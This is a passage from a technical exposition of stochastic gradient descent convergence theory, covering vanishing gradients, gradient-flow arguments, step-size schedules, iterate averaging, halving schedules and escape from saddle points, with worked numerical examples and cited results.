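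### From small gradients now and then to a vanishing gradient

A finite sum of η_t‖∇F‖² does not by itself stop the gradient from becoming large now and then. For example, if η_t = 1/t and ‖∇F‖² were 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, the sum would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Smoothness rules this out because the gradient can't change quickly when the steps are small. Suppose the length of the gradient climbed from below ε/2 to above ε infinitely often. During each climb the parameters would have to move at least ε/(2L). F has converged, so the noise variance stays bounded along the run. Since the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the sum of the noise displacements also converges, and noise accounts for a vanishing part of the distance in late climbs. The rest must come from the gradients, none of which is longer than ε during the climb, so the step sizes in each climb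 must add up to at least about 1/(2L). Since ‖∇F‖² is at least ε²/4 throughout, each climb adds at least about ε²/(8L) to the sum of η_t‖∇F‖². That sum is finite, so there can be only finitely many climbs, and the gradient tends to zero.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, use this argument for errors that are not random, and prove a more general result for random noise. They assume the Robbins–Monro conditions, a smooth F and unbiased noise whose variance is at most A(1 + ‖∇F‖²) for some constant A. They do not require F to have a lower bound, or the parameters or gradients to stay bounded. Almost surely, either F(θ(t)) falls to −∞, or F(θ(t)) converges and ∇F(θ(t)) tends to zero. In the second case, any point that the parameters come arbitrarily close to infinitely often is a stationary point.

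Without a lower bound on F, V_t could be negative and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem would not apply directly. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis instead pick a small number δ and divide part of the run into stretches, each beginning when the gradient's length is at least δ. A stretch ends when the gradient's length leaves the range from half to twice its initial value, or when the step sizes in the stretch add up to a fixed total. Dividing the noise by the gradient's length at the start of the stretch keeps its variance bounded, so the sum of the scaled noise converges. From some step onwards the noise is then too weak to end a stretch early, and every stretch lowers F by at least a fixed amount. If there are infinitely many stretches, F falls to −∞. If there are finitely many, the gradient's length eventually stays below δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the gradient tends to zero unless F falls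 to −∞.

A loss is usually non-negative, so F can't fall to −∞. More usefully for training, the theorem also covers many updates that don't follow the plain gradient. The average update only has to make an acute angle with the downhill direction, a condition the theorem makes quantitative. The update can also depend on the whole history of the run, which allows some methods that rescale each parameter's gradient using earlier gradients.

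Neither theorem shows that the parameters converge. Suppose every example has the loss ln(1 + e^(−θ)), as happens when a classifier with a single parameter θ can separate two classes perfectly. The loss falls towards zero as θ grows but has no minimum. Starting from θ = 0 with step sizes 1/t, SGD reaches about θ = 2.6 after a million steps, and θ keeps growing without limit, but ever more slowly. F converges and the gradient tends to zero, as the theorem requires, but θ has no stationary point to approach.

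### Following the gradient flow

A second way to prove convergence compares SGD with a smooth path. The gradient flow is the path a point takes if it moves continuously downhill, with velocity equal to minus the gradient:

dθ/ds = −∇F(θ)

Along this path F changes at the rate −‖∇F‖², so it falls everywhere except at stationary points. In the running example the distance from μ shrinks like e^(−s).

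An SGD step of size η corresponds to time η on the flow. The first Robbins–Monro condition therefore gives SGD infinite flow time, but this time can accumulate slowly. With steps of size 1/t, the first million steps cover 14.4 units of flow time, and each further unit requires about 2.7 times as many steps in total.

The total noise in a window of flow time of fixed length, say one unit, shrinks as the window starts later in the run. With steps 1/t, a window that starts after step 1,000 ends near step 2,718, and its noise has a total variance of about 0.0006σ². If the window starts after step 1,000,000, the variance is about 0.0000006σ². Later windows contain more steps, but each step is so much smaller that the noise averages out. SGD therefore follows the flow from its current position more and more closely over any window of fixed length. Benaïm and Hirsch named a path with this property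 an asymptotic pseudotrajectory.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues credit Ljung (1977) with the first proof that individual SGD runs converge if the parameters stay bounded. They take the main tools for their own proof from Benaïm's *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999). A bounded path that follows the flow in this sense converges to a connected set of stationary points on which F is constant. A connected set is in one piece, such as a single point or the floor of a curved trough. If stationary points are isolated, the parameters converge to one of them.

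The proof also needs Sard's theorem, which requires F to be differentiable as many times as there are parameters. The theorem implies that the values F takes at stationary points do not fill any interval. Without this, the parameters might keep drifting along a continuous range of stationary points while F kept changing, because the flow is zero there and even slight noise could move them.

This approach gives more information than the supermartingale proof about where the parameters go, and it works with a wider range of step sizes. But Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that it requires the average update to depend only on the current parameters. An update that rescales gradients by their history doesn't meet this condition.

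### When the parameters escape to infinity

Following the flow over every finite window is not enough if the parameters run off to infinity. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show this with a flow in the plane. The first coordinate, x_1, increases at speed 1 and the second shrinks at the rate 1/(1 + x_1), so every path of the flow approaches the horizontal axis. A path that moves right at the same speed but stays at height 1 never gets closer to the axis. It is still an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, because the flow's pull towards the axis weakens as x_1 grows. From x_1 = 999, the flow lowers the height by only about 1% over 10 units of time, and the discrepancy over a window of that length shrinks towards zero further out.

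For this reason, much of the earlier literature simply assumed that the parameters stay bounded. That is hard to check before a run. Mertikopoulos and colleagues derive it from conditions on F and the noise:

- F has a bounded gradient and is smooth.
- For every level below the highest value of F, the region where F is below that level is bounded.
- For some ε > 0, the region where the gradient is shorter than ε is bounded, so the gradient doesn't fade far out.
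- The noise averages to zero, and for some q ≥ 2 the average of its length to the power q is below a fixed bound everywhere.

Under these conditions, and with steps proportional to 1/n^p for a suitable p, the parameters almost surely stay bounded. The proof first shows that they repeatedly come close to the stationary points, because F would otherwise fall without limit. They can't get far away during the next window of flow time. By the end of the window, the flow has either lowered F by a fixed amount or brought the parameters close to the stationary points, and SGD follows the flow closely enough to end up in the same bounded region. The same argument then applies to the next window. This boundedness completes the proof of their Theorem 2, that the parameters converge to a connected set of stationary points on which F is constant.

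Three simple functions show what the conditions on F allow.

| Condition on F | ½(θ − μ)² | ln(1 + e^(−θ)) | −e^(−θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | yes | yes | yes |
| Bounded gradient | no | yes | yes |
| Low regions bounded | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient doesn't fade far out | yes | no | no |

The second function is the classifier loss whose parameter grows forever. When its parameter grows without bound, the two conditions about distant regions fail, and so does the conclusion that the parameters approach stationary points. Smoothness and the conditions on the noise still hold. The parameters still track the flow over finite windows, since this doesn't require them to be bounded. F still converges, and its gradient still tends to zero.

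The third function is a single dip in a plain that gets flatter with distance. Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, the noise displacements have a finite sum, so noise alone can't carry the parameters to infinity. With slower decay, such as 1/t^0.4, the sum is not finite. SGD far out on the plain is then almost a pure random walk, and in three or more dimensions a random walk may never return.

The running example, though simple, does not meet the conditions in the first column, because its gradient θ − μ grows without bound. The Robbins–Siegmund argument still proves that it converges, but this theorem as stated does not. The running example does satisfy Bottou's assumption that the gradient pushes the parameters back when they are far away, which also keeps them bounded.

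### Slower step sizes

The flow argument can work even when the squared step sizes have an infinite sum. If the noise has a bounded q-th moment (the average of its length to the power q), Mertikopoulos and colleagues allow steps proportional to 1/n^p for 2/(q + 2) < p ≤ 1. If only the variance is bounded, then q = 2 and p must exceed 1/2, as the Robbins–Monro conditions also require. The lower limit falls to 1/3 for q = 4 and 1/4 for q = 6. If the noise has a fixed maximum length, any positive p up to 1 works.

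Higher moments of the noise matter when step sizes decay slowly, because rare, very large errors can still move the parameters far. Suppose the noise is longer than x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so its variance is finite. With steps 1/t^(1/4), the noise at step t moves the parameters by more than 1 whenever it is longer than t^(1/4), which has probability 1/t^(3/4). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so such jumps never stop if the noise is independent from step to step. On average, about 120 of them occur in the first million steps. With steps 1/t, the expected number over an infinite run is about 1.2.

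Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, still allow steps that shrink more slowly, and they weaken several other assumptions. The step sizes must never increase, their sum must be infinite, and the sum of their p-th powers must be finite for some p > 2. (This p is not the one in the decay rate 1/n^p.) Steps of 1/√t qualify with any p above 2, and steps of 1/t^(1/4) with any p above 4. F must be smooth and bounded below, it must grow without limit far from the origin, and its values must be bounded wherever its gradient is close to zero. The gradient can be unbounded, so the running example now qualifies if its numbers have enough finite moments.

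The conditions on the noise are also weaker than those of Mertikopoulos and colleagues. The average squared length of the gradient estimate may grow in proportion to 1 + ‖∇F‖². The p-th moment of the estimate must be bounded only where F is below a certain level, and this is enough for F(θ(t)) to converge almost surely to the value of F at some stationary point. If the moment of order 2p − 2 is also bounded wherever F is close to such a value, the gradient tends to zero almost surely and in mean square.

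The proof counts how often F climbs through a band of values, as the gambler does in the explanation of Doob's theorem. By Sard's theorem, any interval contains a narrower band that includes no value F takes at a stationary point. Inside this band, the gradient's length stays above some fixed positive number, so F can climb through only against a steady downhill pull. Jin and colleagues show that the average number of climbs is finite. If F kept oscillating between two levels, it would have to climb through some such band infinitely often, so F must converge.

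Bounding the number of climbs requires bounding sums of η_t‖∇F‖² over the times F spends in a band, which can't be done directly without the second Robbins–Monro condition. The proof therefore divides the range just below the band into thinner bands. The sum for each band is at most a constant plus a constant multiple of the sum for the next band down, in which η_t appears to one higher power. After enough bands, η_t appears to the power p or higher, and the sum is finite by assumption.

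Results about averages over many runs need less than results about almost every single run. Adding up the one-step inequality with varying step sizes no larger than 1/L gives Weissmann's bound on the smallest average of ‖∇F‖² up to a given step:

(2(F(θ(1)) − F*) + Lσ² Σ η_t²) / Σ η_t

This goes to zero even if the squared steps have an infinite sum, as long as that sum grows more slowly than the sum of the steps. With L = 1 and steps 1/√t, the ratio of the sum of squared steps to the sum of steps is 0.007 after a million steps. With steps 1/t it is 0.11, because the steps add up to only 14.4. Steps that make almost sure convergence easy to prove can therefore give a guarantee that improves slowly over any realistic number of steps. The best almost sure rates are still being researched. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) gives nearly matching upper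 and lower bounds for the final parameters when F is convex.

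## How fast a 1/t step size converges

The convergence proofs leave open how long a run takes. In the running example with steps of 1/t, the answer is exact. If the estimate is the mean of the first t − 1 numbers, moving it 1/t of the way to the next one makes it the mean of all t, so every number has the same weight, however early it arrived. The mean squared distance from μ is then σ²/t, as the recursion for e_t showed, and the average excess error is half of that:

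σ²/(2t)

For σ² = 4 this is 0.02 after 100 numbers and 0.002 after 1,000. The distance from μ shrinks only like 1/√t, so each additional correct decimal place takes 100 times as many numbers. The Cramér–Rao bound, a statistical limit on the precision of estimates, implies that no unbiased estimate from t normally distributed numbers has a smaller mean squared distance from μ.

Choosing each step size to minimise the mean squared distance after that step also gives 1/t. If the current mean squared distance is e, a step of size η changes it to (1 − η)²e + η²σ², which is lowest at η = e/(e + σ²). After t − 1 numbers, e is σ²/(t − 1), so the best η is exactly 1/t. If the initial guess has mean squared distance e_0, the same rule gives steps of 1/(t + σ²/e_0), so the guess has the same weight as σ²/e_0 numbers.

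### The constant in front of 1/t

Near a minimum θ* with positive curvature λ, the gradient is approximately λ(θ − θ*). In the running example λ is 1. For general λ and steps of c/t, the mean squared distance from the minimum follows

e_t = (1 − cλ/t)² e_(t−1) + c²σ²/t²

The noise that enters at step s has variance c²σ²/s². Between step s and step t, the factors (1 − cλ/r)² shrink it by about (s/t)^(2cλ), so that about c²σ² s^(2cλ−2)/t^(2cλ) is left. The total over all s depends on the product cλ:

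- If cλ is above ½, the sum of s^(2cλ−2) keeps growing, and e_t approaches c²σ²/((2cλ − 1)t).
- If cλ is exactly ½, the sum grows like log t, and e_t is about c²σ²(log t)/t.
- If cλ is below ½, the sum has a finite limit, and e_t shrinks only like t^(−2cλ).

The starting distance, squared, also shrinks like t^(−2cλ). Above the threshold it soon becomes negligible next to the noise.

The factor c²/(2cλ − 1) is smallest at c = 1/λ. The mean squared distance is then σ²/(λ²t), and the excess error is σ²/(2λt). The table compares other choices of c after a million steps. The runs start at the minimum, so all of the distance comes from noise.

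| cλ | Speed | Mean squared distance relative to cλ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | t^(−1/2) | 179 |
| 0.5 | (log t)/t | 3.7 |
| 0.75 | 1/t | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1/t | 1 |
| 2 | 1/t | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1/t | 5.3 |

With cλ = 0.25, a million steps give the same precision as about 5,600 steps with cλ = 1. About 78% of the remaining noise variance comes from the first ten steps, because later steps are too small to correct that early noise.

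In the long run, then, it is much safer to choose c too large than too small, but a large c can cause trouble at the start. With steps of 10/t in the running example, the first step multiplies the distance from μ by −9, and after four steps the distance is 126 times what it was, even without noise. The tenth step has size 1 and removes this error. In a problem where the noise grows with the distance, or where F has other local minima, later steps may not correct the error. A common precaution is to use c/(t + m) for some large m, which shrinks the first steps and leaves the later ones almost unchanged.

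The threshold of ½ also applies to functions other than parabolas. In *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) derive a 1/t bound for every strongly convex F when cλ exceeds ½, where λ is now the lowest curvature anywhere. Their constant contains a bound on the mean squared gradient in place of σ². The slow case is also an old result, which Major and Révész list among known lemmas in a paper on the Robbins–Monro process.

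### A billion steps to cover a distance of one

Nemirovski and colleagues illustrate the slow case by minimising F(x) = x²/10 from x = 1, with steps of 1/t and no noise. These steps would be ideal for a curvature of 1, but the curvature here is 0.2. Step t multiplies x by 1 − 1/(5t), so for large t, x is close to 0.86 t^(−1/5) after t steps.

So x is about 0.22 after a thousand steps, 0.054 after a million and 0.0136 after a billion. (The paper puts the last value above 0.015, which is slightly too high.) A constant step size of 1 would bring x below 0.0136 in 20 steps, and a step size of 5/t, where c equals 1/λ, would reach the minimum in one step.

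The run is slow because the sum of 1/t grows only like log t, from 14.4 after a million steps to 21.3 after a billion. To halve x, the sum must grow by another 3.5, which takes 32 times as many steps. The first 750 steps account for half of the total after a million. If those steps go badly, for instance because a few extreme examples throw the parameters far off, the remaining 999,250 steps must correct the error with step sizes that add up to only the same amount.

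Convergence is even slower if the curvature at the minimum is zero. For F(x) = x⁴, Nemirovski and colleagues show that x shrinks no faster than 1/√(log t) when the step size is proportional to 1/t. Starting from x = 1/6, x is still about 0.07 after a billion steps of size 1/t.

### One step size for many directions

With several parameters, F usually has different curvatures in different directions, but the same c applies to all of them. Suppose the curvatures at the minimum are 1 and 0.01. Setting c = 1 is ideal for the steep direction, but cλ is then 0.01 in the flat direction, where 87% of the starting distance remains after a million steps. Setting c = 100 is ideal for the flat direction, but cλ is then 100 in the steep direction, where the mean squared distance ends up about 50 times larger than with c = 1.

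One solution is to use a different c for each direction. Huang (2021), in *Acceleration of Stochastic Approximation by Averaging*, recounts that Chung (1954) and Fabian (1968) obtained the optimal rate with steps equal to the inverse of the curvature at the minimum, divided by t. This requires knowing the curvature at the minimum before finding the minimum. With d parameters the curvature is a d-by-d matrix, so for a model with a million parameters it has 10¹² entries.

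Other researchers tried to choose better step sizes without that matrix. Goldstein (1988), in *On the choice of step size in the Robbins-Monro procedure*, compared several schedules, including c/(t log t) and powers of t, and found that a procedure of Fabian's gave the best rate. Kesten's 1958 adaptive rule, described in *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, sets the step size by the number of times the parameter has changed direction. Far from the minimum, successive moves mostly go the same way, so the steps stay large, while near the minimum noise makes the moves alternate, so the steps shrink. Delyon and Juditsky (1993), in *Accelerated Stochastic Approximation*, proved that a version of Kesten's rule for several parameters converges with probability one.

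### Averaging the parameters

Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 found a simpler solution, which is to run SGD with steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t and return the average of all the parameter settings visited instead of the last one. The average does not affect the SGD updates. It requires storing only one extra copy of the parameters, because a running update with weight 1/t computes it, just as the running example computes the mean of the numbers.

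To see why this works, write the gradient estimate near a minimum as λ(θ(t) − θ*) + ξ_t, where ξ_t is the noise. Rearranging the SGD update gives

λ(θ(t) − θ*) = (θ(t) − θ(t+1))/η_t − ξ_t

Now average both sides over T steps. If the step size is a constant η, the differences θ(t) − θ(t+1) cancel in a chain, and only (θ(1) − θ(T+1))/(ηT) is left of them. This shrinks like 1/T, while the average of the noise terms has a typical size of σ/√T. For large T the noise therefore dominates, and the average setting θ̄ satisfies

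θ̄ − θ* ≈ −(1/λ) × (average of ξ_1, …, ξ_T)

The average of the iterates has a mean squared distance from the minimum of about σ²/(λ²T), the same as for steps of c/t with the ideal c. This value doesn't depend on the step size, so achieving it doesn't require knowing λ. With several parameters, the inverse of the curvature matrix replaces 1/λ, so each direction is scaled correctly even though the algorithm never computes the matrix.

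In the running example with a constant step size of 0.1, averaging a million settings lowers the mean squared distance to the minimum from its floor of 0.053σ² to about 0.000001σ². Constant steps work this well only if the gradient is linear in the parameters, as it is for squared loss in linear regression. Otherwise, the average gradient over the settings visited differs from the gradient at their average, and θ̄ settles slightly away from the minimum. With shrinking steps, the settings gather so closely around the minimum that this difference disappears.

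For strongly convex F and steps of 1/t^a with a between ½ and 1, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a mean squared distance from the minimum of order 1/t^a for the last iterate and 1/t for the average of the iterates. *Lectures on optimization* adds that the average's deviation from the minimum, multiplied by √t, approaches a normal distribution, so one can attach error bars to the result. Dippon and Renz (1997) extended averaging to procedures that estimate the gradient from noisy values of F. These averaged procedures also reach the best rate for their setting without requiring a known lower bound on the smallest curvature.

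Averaging keeps its advantage even if the noise has infinite variance. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) covers heavy-tailed noise whose variance may be infinite, where α ≤ 2 measures how quickly the tails fall off. With steps of c/t, the last setting converges at its fastest rate if c times the smallest curvature exceeds 1 − 1/α, which is ½ in the usual case α = 2. The spread of the average is still no larger than that of the last setting with c/t steps.

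A plain average includes the early settings, so the effect of the starting distance fades more slowly in the average than in the last setting. For this reason, people often wait some number of steps before they start averaging. Lacoste-Julien, Schmidt and Bach (2012) instead give the setting at step t a weight of t + 1, and obtain a 1/t rate for strongly convex functions, including those with kinks.

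Averaging the iterates causes a more serious problem when the function has several valleys. If a run on x·cos(πx) spends half its time near −0.27 and half near 1.09, the average is 0.41, where F is about 0.11, higher than at either minimum. Averaging is reliable only after the run has settled in one valley.

### Finite runs and flat functions

The formulas above describe large t. Bach and Moulines (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning*, proved bounds for any number of steps, with step sizes C/t^α. For strongly convex F with curvature at least μ, smoothness constant L and α below 1, the mean squared distance of the last setting is at most

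4Cσ²/(μt^α) + a term for the starting distance

For α < 1, the starting term eventually falls faster than any power of t, whereas for α = 1 it falls only like a power of t. Large steps inflate the starting term in both cases. At α = 1 the bound multiplies it by exp(2L²C²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for LC = 5. A similar factor appears for α < 1, but the starting term decays fast enough to offset it eventually.

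For averaged settings, the leading term in Bach and Moulines's bound doesn't depend on C or α, and for independent examples it equals the Cramér–Rao bound. The next two terms are of order t^(α−2) and t^(−2α). These orders are equal at α = 2/3, which suggests using that value. At α = 1 averaging doesn't help, because if c is too small, the average converges as slowly as the last setting.

The choice of α matters more when F is convex but may be flat at its minimum. The table shows guaranteed rates for the excess error. The two columns for general convex functions also assume bounded gradients.

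| Step size | Strongly convex, last | Strongly convex, average | Convex, last | Convex, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/√t | 1/√t | 1/t | (log t)/t^(1/4) | (log t)/√t |
| C/t^(2/3) | 1/t^(2/3) | 1/t | 1/t^(1/3) | 1/t^(1/3) |
| C/t | 1/t for large C | 1/t for large C | 1/log t | none |

With steps of C/√t, the average of the parameters has the best possible rate for both kinds of function, apart from a logarithmic factor. Shamir and Zhang (2012) later improved the bound for the final parameters with these steps to (log t)/√t, if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

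Bach and Moulines simulated SGD on a function equal to θ⁴ near its minimum, with heavy noise, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Of the step sizes they compared, C/t gave the lowest error for the last iterate but the highest for the average of the iterates.

Nemirovski and colleagues had also recommended long steps with averaging for general convex functions. In their bound, a step size wrong by a factor of 10 raises the guaranteed error by at most about a factor of 10. With steps of c/t, the same mistake can change the rate itself, as in the example of x²/10. They also show that with steps proportional to 1/√t, averaging only the last half of the run gives the same 1/√t rate without fixing the number of steps beforehand.

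### Near a minimum of a non-convex function

Most of these rates assume that F is convex, or at least that the run is already close to a minimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a rate for non-convex F that accounts for the possibility that the run leaves the area around the minimum. They require a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, a starting point close enough to it, and steps of c/(t + m)^p, with p in the same range as in their convergence theorem. For any tolerance δ, if m is large enough, the run stays near the minimum forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Among the runs that stay, the mean squared distance from the last setting to the minimum is of order 1/t^p.

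When p = 1, the step size decays as 1/t, and the usual condition is that c times the smallest curvature near the minimum must exceed ½. On the curve x·cos(πx), the curvature is about 12.1 at the deep minimum and 6.5 at the shallow one, so c must exceed about 0.041 for the deep minimum and 0.077 for the shallow one. The threshold that applies depends on which minimum the run reaches, and this isn't known in advance.

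The proof starts from the same recursion for the squared distance as in the convex case. It then shows that the total noise that could carry the parameters out of the neighbourhood is at most a multiple of the sum of the squared step sizes. For p = 1 that sum is about c²/m, so halving the allowed probability of escape roughly doubles the m that the proof needs. Noise that averages to zero over all runs may not average to zero over only the runs that stay in the neighbourhood, and much of the proof deals with this problem.

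The theorem applies to a run that is already near a minimum, and steps of 1/t may take very long to get there. Mertikopoulos and colleagues therefore suggest a constant step size for most of the run, then a final "cooldown" with steps of 1/n, where n counts from the start of the cooldown. They tested this by training an 18-layer network for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Cooldowns starting after about 70, 80, 90 and 95 passes all ended with a lower training loss than a constant step size throughout, and accuracy on test images also improved.

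### Halving the step size in blocks

If the last setting has to be good in every direction and the length of the run is known, halving the step size at regular intervals does better than decaying it as any power of t. *The Step Decay Schedule* (Ge, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses this schedule for linear regression with squared loss and fresh examples. It divides a run of T steps into about log T equal blocks and halves the step size after each block. With d parameters and label noise of variance σ², the statistical limit for the excess error is dσ²/(2T), and the last setting comes within a factor of order log T of this limit.

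For step sizes proportional to 1/t^α, with α from ½ to 1 inclusive, the error of the final parameters can provably exceed the limit by a factor of order κ. Here κ is the condition number, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This factor remains even when the constants are tuned to the length of the run. In a simulation with two parameters and 160,000 steps, κ was raised from 50 to 400 and the best constants were searched for at each value. The error of the 1/t^α schedules grew in proportion to κ, but the error of a schedule that repeatedly halves the step size did not grow.

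The recursion for e_t shows why. The large early steps last long enough to remove the effect of the starting point in the flat directions. Each halving of the step size then halves the noise in every direction that has time to settle within a block. A direction stops settling once the product of its curvature, the step size and the block length falls below about 1, and by then its noise is close to the limit. Flat directions reach this point in an early block and steep ones in a late block, so the same schedule works for both.

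The table shows the mean squared distance after a million steps, divided by the limit σ²/(λ²t), for the two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01. The values come from the recursion, again for runs that start at the minimum. The last schedule starts at a step size of 1 and has 20 blocks of 50,000 steps.

| Schedule and output | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t, last | 1 | 127 |
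| 100/(t + 100), last | 50 | 1.0 |
| 1/√t, last | 500 | 5 |
| 1/√t, average | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Halving in blocks, last | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Averaging comes out best here, and halving is the only schedule whose last setting is reasonably good in both directions.

The halving schedule requires knowing T, because T determines the size of the blocks. Ge and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when the output is the last setting. With any step sizes, a run without a planned end returns infinitely often to settings whose error is worse than the limit by a factor of nearly κ. This result does not apply to averaging, because the average is not one of the settings at which SGD computes gradients.

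A limit proportional to d is not useful when a model has more parameters than examples. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) replaces d with an effective dimension in its bound for halving schedules. The effective dimension counts a direction in full if its curvature exceeds 1/(γK), where γ is the initial step size and K is the block length, and counts flatter directions only in part. For example, if the i-th curvature is 1/i² and γK is 10,000, then 100 directions count in full. If halving begins at the first step, the rest add about 33 in total, even if there are infinitely many.

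Wu and colleagues also compared the schedules on each problem, rather than in the worst case as Ge and colleagues had. When the step sizes have the same sum under both schedules and the decay starts partway through the run, the part of the error due to noise is at least as high with power-law decay as with halving, up to a constant factor, whatever the curvatures.

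## From zero gradient to a local minimum

The convergence theorems show only that the gradient of F tends to zero, and the gradient is also zero at saddles and maxima. Random noise or a random starting point is usually enough to rule out convergence to a strict saddle, but leaving the saddle can still take longer than any real run.

### Growth along a downward direction

Suppose F curves downward in some direction at a strict saddle, with curvature −κ. Let y be the position along that direction, measured from the saddle. Near the saddle the gradient along it is about −κy, so a step of size c/t gives

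y(t+1) = (1 + cκ/t) y(t) + (c/t) ξ_t

where ξ_t is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Near a minimum, the factor 1 − cλ/t shrinks the distance. Here the factor is above 1, and the distance grows.

Let P_t be the product of all growth factors before step t. It grows like t^(cκ), and dividing by it gives

y(t)/P_t = y(1) + the sum over s < t of (c/s) ξ_s / P_(s+1)

The noise at step s has a weight of order 1/s^(1+cκ). The squares of these weights have a finite sum, so the right-hand side almost surely converges to a random number Y. If Y is not zero, y(t) grows in proportion to t^(cκ) and leaves the neighbourhood of the saddle.

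Y is zero only if the weighted noise over the infinite run adds up to exactly −y(1). If the noise terms are independent, identically distributed and not constant, their weighted sum has zero probability of equalling any given value. SGD therefore leaves the saddle almost surely, even if it starts exactly on it.

This can be very slow. If y is 0.01 and there is no further noise, t^(cκ) must grow by a factor of 100 before y reaches 1.

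| cκ | Total steps needed, as a multiple of the steps already taken |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ |
| 0.25 | 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 |

Further noise doesn't help much. If the run reaches the saddle at step n, all later noise combined has the same effect as an initial displacement of typical size cσ/√((1 + 2cκ)n). For c = σ = 1, cκ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.009, so 0.01 is a realistic initial displacement. With steps of 1/√t and the same curvature, the displacement would grow from 0.01 to 1 in only about 5,100 steps after the first 10,000.

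Growth alone is enough to move a run away from a saddle unless the run starts exactly in line with it. *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019) shows that gradient descent without noise, with steps of order 1/t or larger, avoids strict saddles from all starting points except a set of zero volume. Steps that shrink faster can leave the run near the saddle. With steps of 1/t² and κ = 1, the growth factors multiply to only 3.7 over an infinite run, so a run that starts 0.01 from the saddle ends 0.037 from it.

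In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2026) prove that gradient descent avoids strict saddles when it picks each step size by trial. They also describe a 2017 result by Du and colleagues that noiseless gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to escape saddles from some starting regions of positive volume. Adding noise that is equally strong in all directions reduces this to polynomially many.

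### Pemantle's argument

The calculation above treats F as exactly quadratic near the saddle. Pemantle proved in 1990 that SGD avoids unstable points without this simplification. His later *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the proof for one parameter and steps of 1/n:

1. If a run converges to the unstable point, the probability of this outcome, given the run so far, must approach 1. It is therefore enough to show that the probability of not converging always stays above some fixed ε > 0.
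2. From step n onwards, the remaining noise has a typical total size of order 1/√n. With at least a fixed probability, it carries the parameter a distance of that order away from the unstable point.
3. The average update then pushes the parameter further away. The noise still to come is also only of order 1/√n, so with at least a fixed probability it fails to bring the parameter back.

The survey applies this to an urn of red and black balls. At each step someone draws three balls with replacement, then adds a ball of the majority colour among those three. The fraction of red balls follows a recursion with steps of about 1/n, and an even split is an unstable point. The theorem implies that the fraction almost surely tends to 0 or 1. Near an even split cκ is ½, so the fraction's distance from ½ doubles when the number of balls in the urn quadruples.

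With several parameters, the proof applies the same argument to a function that measures how far the parameters are from the surface of points that flow into the saddle.

### What the theorems assume

Mertikopoulos and colleagues compare the main results on avoiding saddles. Pemantle's theorem and Brandière and Duflo's, from *Les algorithmes stochastiques contournent-ils les pièges ?* (1996), guarantee that the iterates avoid a saddle with probability one, but only if it has no direction of zero curvature. Such saddles are isolated points, whereas neural networks often have curves or surfaces of stationary points, along which the curvature is zero.

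Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, allow zero-curvature directions at a saddle and bound the number of steps. They require every point to have at least one of three properties:

- The gradient is longer than some fixed length.
- The curvature in some direction is below a fixed negative number.
- A local minimum lies within a fixed distance, and F curves upward around it by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

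F must also be bounded and smooth, with second derivatives that don't change too quickly. The noise must be bounded and include a component drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. SGD with a small constant step size then gets close to a local minimum in polynomially many steps, with probability at least 1 − ζ. The step size has to shrink as ζ does, so no single constant step size gives probability one. Ge and colleagues applied the result to tensor decomposition, a problem with exponentially many saddles and local minima.

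Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended the probability-one result to strict saddle manifolds, which are smooth connected sets of strict saddles, such as the crest of a ridge of constant height. The nonzero curvatures on the set must be bounded away from zero. Their theorem allows any starting point and steps proportional to 1/n^p with 0 < p ≤ 1, but needs bounded noise that pushes in every direction. Together with their convergence theorem, it implies convergence to a set of local minima if every connected set of stationary points consists either of local minima or of such saddles.

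### Noise in every direction

The requirement on the noise is that some b > 0 satisfies

E[max(0, ξ·u) | past] ≥ b

for every direction u of length 1. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the left-hand side is about 0.4σ. The condition ensures that noise always acts along the downward direction, whichever direction that is.

*Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two common reasons why the noise may not act in every direction. First, the noise vanishes at a stationary point where the gradient of every single example is zero. Second, if SGD samples from a fixed set of n examples, the noise lies in a space of at most n − 1 dimensions. The ImageNet benchmark has about a million training images, while standard image models have more than ten million parameters, so millions of directions have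 no noise.

Qiu and colleagues' alternative uses a random starting point. In the one-dimensional calculation, Y is the sum of y(1) and a number that depends only on the noise. Pemantle's approach fixes y(1) and treats the noise as random, whereas Qiu and colleagues fix the whole sequence of examples and treat y(1) as random. For a given sequence, only one value of y(1) makes Y zero, and a y(1) drawn from a distribution with a density has probability zero of taking that value.

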